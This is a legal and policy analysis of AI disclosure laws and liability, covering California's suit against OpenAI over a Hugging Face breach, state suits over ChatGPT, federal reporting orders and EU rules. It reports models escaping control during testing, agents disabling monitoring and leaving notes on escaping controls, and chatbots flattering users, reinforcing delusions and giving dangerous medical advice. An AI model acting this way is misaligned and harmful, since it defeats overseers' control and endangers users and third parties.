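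Bonta's office describes a public nuisance as an interference with rights that many people hold in common, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the state must show that the defendant helped to cause it. The defendant's knowledge can decide the case. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead pigment responsible for lead paint inside homes, but it required proof that they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing of the hazard. A company's published warnings about its own technology are obvious evidence that it knew of the hazards.

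The nuisance claim is harder to prove because the attack did limited damage. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Bonta therefore stresses possible future harm. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint describes fears that rogue agents might interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". A judge will have to decide whether such a risk already interferes with a public right.

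Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court treated each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation, the penalties for both defendants would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count far more violations, such as one for every customer misled. The court orders Bonta seeks probably matter more than the money. They would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, and could dictate how the company tests its models. Such an order would be a substantive rule for one developer, imposed without a vote in the legislature.

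### Where Bonta's evidence came from

Bonta uses OpenAI's old warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to show that it could foresee one, and its assurances about monitoring and secure testing to show that it misled the public. It would be hard to accuse OpenAI of deception if it had published only warnings, and OpenAI could more plausibly claim surprise if it had published only assurances. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, who are suing OpenAI and four other AI companies, write that "Defendants are not wrong" and accept the developers' predictions of catastrophe as true.

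Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Breaking an internal policy isn't illegal in itself, but it can help show that the company's assurances were false or its practices unfair. SB 53, however, requires large developers to publish a framework and makes it illegal to break the promises in it. Bonta could try to treat such a violation as an unlawful business practice as well, but the caption of his complaint cites only the two older laws.

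The table sorts the evidence by origin. It is based on the opening summary of the California Attorney General's complaint and press accounts of the case.

| Origin | Evidence | What it helps Bonta argue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's publications | Warnings about AI cyberattacks; assurances about monitoring and secure testing; reports in late 2026 on agents that could disable monitoring and on models becoming harder to supervise | OpenAI foresaw the danger, misled the public and is still a threat |
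| Outsiders and employees | Hugging Face's alert to OpenAI; similar attacks that third parties helped to identify; a warning by current and former staff about irreversible loss of control | OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, and the July attack was not isolated |
| OpenAI's answers to investigators | More than 80 losses of control during testing | The problem is larger than the public knew |
| Filings under SB 53 | None cited in the opening summary | |

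Most of the material from OpenAI was voluntary, and many of the warnings are years older than SB 53. Some of the newest material could overlap with the transparency reports the law now requires with each new model. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two recent examples. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither publication can prove what OpenAI knew in July, but both support Bonta's claim that the danger is continuing, which he needs to justify a court order about future conduct.

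A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that OpenAI should publish less safety research, even though the research is useful to other developers as well as to Bonta. The deterrent that critics attribute to disclosure mandates is at least as strong for voluntary disclosure, because a company can legally stop publishing.

Bonta, however, got the figure of more than 80 incidents through an investigation. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. California officials said that even the far more serious Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so most of the undisclosed incidents probably did too. If the law had required companies to report every loss of control during testing, Bonta would have had this part of his case earlier and without an investigation, but he got the evidence without such a requirement.

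Investigative subpoenas also have limits. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, complaining that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is only Bonta's account of the dispute. The lawsuit lets him use discovery, and a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over.

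OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its practices were not unusually careless. It helps less on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a danger that every lab has identified. It also does not address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

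OpenAI has disclosed some of the consequences of its models' misaligned activity. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September the company had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had bypassed their security controls or harmed their websites or services. These notices also inform possible plaintiffs of the incidents. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact for two groups reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The dismissals show that the company limits what outsiders can learn, but they are not evidence that it does so out of fear of lawsuits.

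### Florida and the suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The case concerns a different danger, ChatGPT's effects on the people who use it. The suit has ten counts, on grounds that include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names Altman personally as a defendant.

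The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) draws much of its early evidence from advertising. OpenAI had assured parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and Altman had promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state contrasts this with an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. Its account of Altman's conduct relies on a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people. The complaint also quotes internal writings about turning OpenAI into a profit-making company, citing press coverage of the diary that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from weeks earlier at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

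The most serious allegations concern violence. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes more than 270 messages, revealed in court documents, between ChatGPT and the student who killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. In them, he allegedly discussed weapons, timing and campus locations. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced subpoenas to OpenAI over the shooting before he sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A law like SB 53 would have contributed little to such a case, because it doesn't require a company to publish conversations with its users.

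The eight states that sued in October were Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. The states followed a consumer-protection strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than one company.

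Attorneys general can also collect evidence before deciding whether to sue. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of them served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June. The subpoena covered documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, children and elderly people, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. Less than three weeks after Hugging Face announced its breach, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. They wanted any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). A company that destroys records after a preservation demand can face penalties in court, though the demand doesn't require it to hand them over.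 SB 53 has no comparable effect on the raw records of an AI model's behaviour, which may reveal more than any summary the company writes.

The Raine family's private suit against OpenAI also came before the disclosure law SB 53 passed, and by October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits. One, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), combines claims of defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition with a claim of "negligent undertaking". This theory applies when someone takes on a task meant to protect others and performs it carelessly. Plaintiffs might be able to use it to turn a voluntary safety programme into a legal duty, even where no statute imposes one.

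The suits over ChatGPT and the suit over the Hugging Face attack differ in who holds the evidence. When a chatbot harms a user, the conversation remains on a phone or in a police file, and the family can often reconstruct what happened without the company's help. When a model escapes during an internal test, the developer may hold nearly all the records, and outsiders learn of the escape only if the model damages something of theirs. A disclosure mandate is therefore likely to add little to lawsuits over chatbot conversations, but it could add a lot to lawsuits over escapes from internal tests.

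### When a published safety plan becomes enforceable

SB 53 creates one new kind of exposure, and a watchdog tried to use it within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking that plan, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

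The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about which safeguards the "high" rating required. The framework includes special safeguards to stop a high-risk model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

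Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It said proxy tests and its internal experts' judgement supported that conclusion, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity and thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

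Without SB 53, the argument would mostly have been about OpenAI's reputation. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an earlier attempt to enforce the company's safety commitments. The plaintiff asked a Hawaii court to halt OpenAI's deployments there until it carried out its published safety framework and restored an earlier pledge to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research. That suit had to argue that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance or a defect in its product. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for the broken commitment itself, without proving that anyone was hurt. The law excuses some misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no matching excuse for failing to follow the framework, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own plan might still be liable.

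Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nine months later, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Under the statute, an ambiguous framework clearly creates legal risk, but developers can't learn from the Codex dispute how a judge would interpret one.

### Why a developer might promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own plan, describes it honestly and may change it when necessary. This freedom also gives a careful company an incentive to choose a modest plan. The company risks a penalty if it promises a specific safeguard at a specific level of risk and a product team fails to apply it. It can avoid nearly all of that risk by promising only "appropriate safeguards".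 SB 53 lists subjects that the plan must cover, but the company can address each in general terms.

OpenAI's clarification is small, but it affects which models need the special measures. If the measures apply to every model with high cyber risk, GPT-5.3-Codex needed them. If they apply only to models that are also highly autonomous, and OpenAI relies on proxy tests of autonomy, many fewer releases may need them. OpenAI says it was explaining what the framework had always meant, while its critics think the company lowered the requirement after the fact. Clearer drafting would settle which reading applies to the next model, but OpenAI decides whether the clearer version is stricter or looser.

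The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if they approached certain red lines. KQED reported the finding in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for about half a year. The timing fits the critics' prediction, but KQED's report doesn't link the changes to the law, and a company in a close race would want to drop a pledge to pause anyway. The evidence would point more clearly to SB 53 if a developer had deleted a promise from its legally binding framework but kept repeating it in blog posts.

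It is also unclear how much the public loses when a company withdraws a promise because a state can enforce it. If the company never meant to keep the promise, withdrawing it removes a false reassurance. The loss is greater when engineers were following the promise and lawyers loosen it to guard against an occasional mistake. The company may then become less careful, and outsiders can no longer tell whether it has. A smaller penalty for breaches that the company reports and corrects would give lawyers less reason to loosen such promises, and would still discourage promises made in bad faith.

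### When a required filing contradicts a public claim

Plaintiffs can also compare what a developer tells a regulator with what it tells everyone else. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that investors and customers can check their other statements against every transparency report, incident report and summary of training data. The three are partners at the law firm Cooley, writing for companies that might be sued. They point out that fraud and consumer-protection statutes already punish false claims about AI. The new state laws add many more detailed records in which a contradiction might appear.

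In their example, a company's transparency report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If its chief executive then tells investors that it has robust reporting across all the AI systems its customers build, the report can help show that the claim was too broad. Confidential records carry a similar risk. Connecticut's new law requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic AI risk. If such a company played down those risks in public and its shares fell after a disaster, investors could use the summaries to argue that its leaders knew the risks were greater than the company had said.

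Pao and colleagues illustrate the danger with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but state and federal reporting rules required the company to describe what had happened. The full account reached the public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared the regulatory record with the public statements and let key claims proceed. The judge found the gaps sufficient to support the investors' allegations that the statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind, known as scienter.

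The mandatory reports clearly helped those investors. But the investors accused Cruise of giving the public an incomplete account, and a company that had told the public and its regulators the same thing would have been in a much stronger position. This kind of liability gives a developer a reason to make its public statements more accurate. A developer could also avoid contradicting itself by writing a less candid report to the regulator, but it would then risk violating the reporting law.

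The same judge found "fully driverless" too loose a description of Cruise's cars to support a legal claim, because investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The investors could test "Level 4 autonomy" against the facts, because that term has a technical definition. Pao and colleagues advise AI companies to use the same terms in all their filings and statements, document the basis for each claim before making it, and watch for words such as "all" and "fully". They think plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. They say courts often treat general assurances about safety or responsible governance as puffery, which is promotional talk too vague to be false in law.

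This advice concerns marketing and investor relations, and most of it would make a company's claims more accurate. But as a whole, it encourages developers to reserve precise statements for documents that a law requires, some of which the public never sees. Developers have a growing reason to follow it because of shareholder suits. Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

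## Federal AI reporting in the United States, 2023 to 2026

The first federal reporting duty for frontier AI did not develop into stricter rules. President Joe Biden created it by executive order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal disproves the strongest version of the critics' argument, that disclosure duties only grow. But by the end of 2026, Trump's administration had set up its own pre-release review of powerful models, and six large companies had promised the administration they would hire outside safety auditors.

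### What Biden's order made developers report

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and records from companies to ensure American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing, or intending to develop, large general-purpose models that might seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

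These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The tests covered whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. Such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days at full speed.

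The reporting duty set no safety standard for models, but elsewhere in the order Biden prepared for stricter rules. He asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend how to regulate models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including through required safety evaluations. He also told agencies to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. He gave these instructions before any company had filed a report, so the reports cannot have prompted them, though the reports could later have supplied evidence for stricter rules.

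The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have to disclose any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

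Under the proposal, the department could expand the reporting duty. Its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" a list of topics that ended with any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The department also said the answers would help it decide whether the government needed to act to make models safer or prevent their theft and misuse. Using the answers this way resembles the "evidence-generating policy" that California's expert group later recommended.

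The risk of lawsuits was smaller because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing such reports unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. This would have kept plaintiffs from reading a company's filing, whereas anyone can read a framework published under SB 53. Plaintiffs might still have been able to demand the underlying test results from the company in discovery.

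### Objections to the reporting duty

Republicans mostly attacked the legal basis. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She noted that he had invoked the act for AI reporting but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. At a House hearing in March 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw "pretty excessive overreach from the statute", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the Commerce Department to withdraw its proposal, calling it an abuse of a Korean War-era power that would burden developers and risk exposing their business secrets.

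These critics were describing a kind of creep in the use of an older law. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act long before anyone trained a large AI model, and the Commerce Department already had regulations and an approved survey programme for studying defence industries. The department planned to use both for AI, so it needed no new vote in Congress. As in Volokh's camera example, an existing system made the next step easier.

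Industry groups were less hostile. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, supported the aim of the order but had concerns about quarterly reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the department to keep the reports confidential and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Supporters of regulation wanted to expand the reporting duty before it had become permanent. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended more extensive quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of computer chips. A chip registry would have had much the same effect as Volokh's gun register, since a government would need to know where the chips were before it could limit computing power.

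After reading the public comments, the Institute for Law & AI thought that a court challenge was unlikely and that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

### Repeal and partial return

Trump revoked Biden's order less than a day after taking office. He used an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had not finalised its rule, and the reports had not led to a binding federal safety standard for frontier models. The timing suggests that the change of government was the cause, since Trump had hardly had time to study the companies' filings and conclude that the government didn't need them.

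The episode is weaker evidence about laws like SB 53, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, whereas California's legislature would have to vote to repeal a statute. The duty also lasted less than 15 months, and several of Volokh's mechanisms take longer than that to work, because officials must gain experience and voters must get used to a rule. But the order's threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the duty, since both SB 1047 and SB 53 used it.

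In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days for the review. Trump reportedly worried that the draft would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as voluntary and notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

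Unlike Biden's order, Trump's does not compel companies to report. The trade publication PPC Land overlooked this important difference when it called Trump's order a "full circle" in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). However, a company that takes part now gives officials access to the model itself, which may reveal more than the company's own account of its tests.

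The White House linked the order to software flaws found by models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Trump signed the order, the first step back towards oversight, six weeks before Hugging Face announced the July attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Officials were responding to a new capability. Reports under Biden's order cannot have revealed what Mythos could do, because the duty to report had ended more than a year earlier.

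### The White House Accord

After the July attack, the administration sought commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised outside evaluation, review by an independent board committee, and internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment.

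Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which the accord had not set. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

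| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, until Trump repealed it | Voluntary for developers | Voluntary |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to models before release | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Who examines it | Commerce Department, in confidence | Federal agencies, in classified reviews | Internal team, auditor and board committee |

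Companies are expected to do more under the accord than under Biden's order, but no law requires them to comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found that the administration had announced no way to enforce it. A company that missed the December deadline would break a promise to the president but would not be fined for that alone.

Although the promises are voluntary, they could create much of the legal exposure that critics associate with disclosure mandates. State attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over safety assurances that they say were misleading, and a signatory that falsely claimed to have met its commitments would risk a similar suit. If a developer copied the commitments into the framework that SB 53 requires, California could penalise it for breaking them. Audits would also produce findings that plaintiffs could request in discovery, unless a privilege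 protected them.

The accord could also lead to binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Duball, however, wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. Some signatories expected more to follow, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord wasn't "the only thing we will ever do".

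### Preemption and the companies' own proposals

Federal law could also stop creep in the states. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek. This could block much of what California's lawmakers proposed in December and, depending on the final wording, parts of SB 53. It resembles a weak version of the up-front assurance Volokh recommends, because it would expire and Congress could add federal duties in the meantime.

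In December 2025, Trump ordered work on a national AI policy (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The White House (2026) later proposed a framework, which has not become law. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, the public could lose access to required safety information and the protection that stricter state rules provide.

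Some developers want Congress to require much more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. It would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

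David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example by securing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic has such an interest in some of the proposed duties, because it already tests its models extensively and can afford more testing. The charge fits the waiting period less well, since the wait would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't determine whether the danger justifies the rule.

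Amodei's proposal also complicates the idea that regulators are imposing ever heavier duties on reluctant companies. A smaller developer that had agreed only to disclosure could still see such rules as creep, and would have reason to blame its larger competitors as well as the government.

### Why federal oversight came back

Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, while Duball points to cybersecurity incidents and developers' own calls to slow down. Neither traces it to anything a company filed under a reporting law. The December commitments fit their explanations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they include controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the attack on Hugging Face fairly well.

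The companies' positions also mattered, since a voluntary accord needs companies willing to sign it, but the same incidents had influenced those positions, most clearly OpenAI's. The administration's politics better explain why the commitments remained voluntary. Biden had been prepared to use compulsory powers before any comparable attack had happened, while Trump preferred self-policing even afterwards.

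Confidential filings may have had influence that outsiders cannot see, particularly on the officials who drafted Biden's proposed rule. On the public record, though, federal oversight shrank when the administration changed and returned as models became more dangerous. If the 2023 reporting duty had survived, companies would have been giving the Commerce Department results from tests of their models' ability to find and exploit software flaws throughout 2025 and early 2026. Officials might then have seen the danger sooner and acted before the July attack, which would have given critics a much better example of required disclosures leading to stricter rules.

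## The European Union's link between AI documentation and product liability

In much of Europe, a person who sues a company traditionally gets far less access to its files than US discovery allows. A European Union directive, which member states had to apply from 9 December 2026, narrows this gap for people injured by defective products, including software. They can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A separate EU law, the AI Act, already requires AI developers to keep many of the records an injured person would want. How the two laws work together is still untested, because the directive covers only products placed on the market on or after 9 December.

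### What the AI Act makes developers record

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the main documentation duty. A developer must keep an up-to-date technical file on each model, covering "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". It must give the file on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also publish a summary of the model's training content and give information to companies that build on the model.

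Authorities must keep the technical file confidential, so the public is entitled to see less than under California's SB 53. Open-source models don't need a technical file unless they pose systemic risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024).

Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger that could spread across society. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, so the Act has required more than disclosure from the start.

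Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply in another way. Signatories promise to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model's release, which is normally also how long injured people have to sue under the new directive.

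| Duty | Who receives the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, including test results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | In force since August 2025 |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | In force since August 2025 |
| Summary of training content | The public | In force since August 2025 |
| Risk assessment, risk reduction and cybersecurity (systemic-risk models) | AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
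| Serious-incident reports (systemic-risk models) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
| Risk management, documentation and logging for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Mainly authorities | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delayed the duties for high-risk uses. According to its preamble, technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. They also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

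### The AI Office's first requests

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By then OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required.

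*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during tests, both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

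The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law covers such failures. If the Commission uses the companies' replies to fine them, that will be liability creep. The attacks were already public, so the Commission would probably have investigated without any incident report, but the replies are more likely to affect the investigation's outcome.

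### What the new directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Like the old law, it imposes liability without fault, so a manufacturer that took all reasonable care must still pay for damage caused by a defect in its product. The old law still governs products already on the market, but a substantial software update can bring an older product under the new directive.

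The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product in Article 4. Its preamble adds that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and that their providers count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its losses from OpenAI's attack. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which will often be true of a model still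 being tested. The directive therefore suits claims like the Raine family's, over their son's conversations with ChatGPT, much better than claims over models that escape from internal tests.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A later, safer version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. This rule resembles the American one on repairs made after an accident.

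A directive works through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's law took effect on 9 December, according to Hesse's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country without a new law, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

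### A claim from injury to judgment

Suppose a developer trains its own model and releases a chatbot that runs on it in Germany in February 2027. A woman with epilepsy in Hamburg discusses her medication with the chatbot for several weeks. At first it tells her to ask her doctor, but late in a long conversation it says she can safely stop taking the drug. She stops, has a seizure and breaks her hip.

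To obtain the developer's records, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, but she does not yet have to prove it (Article 9(1)). She has the conversation and her medical records, and documents published elsewhere could also help. If a transparency report filed under California's SB 53 says that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, a court in Hamburg can take that into account. A disclosure mandate in one country can therefore help a claimant in another obtain documents that the mandate does not make public.

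She can then ask for evidence that the developer holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, so she is unlikely to get the whole technical file. She would have a good case for obtaining the results of tests on medical advice and long conversations, the related parts of the risk assessment, and any incident reports about similar injuries. The AI Act's confidentiality rule probably won't block disclosure, because it restricts what authorities do with documents they have obtained, while Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive covers evidence the defendant holds.

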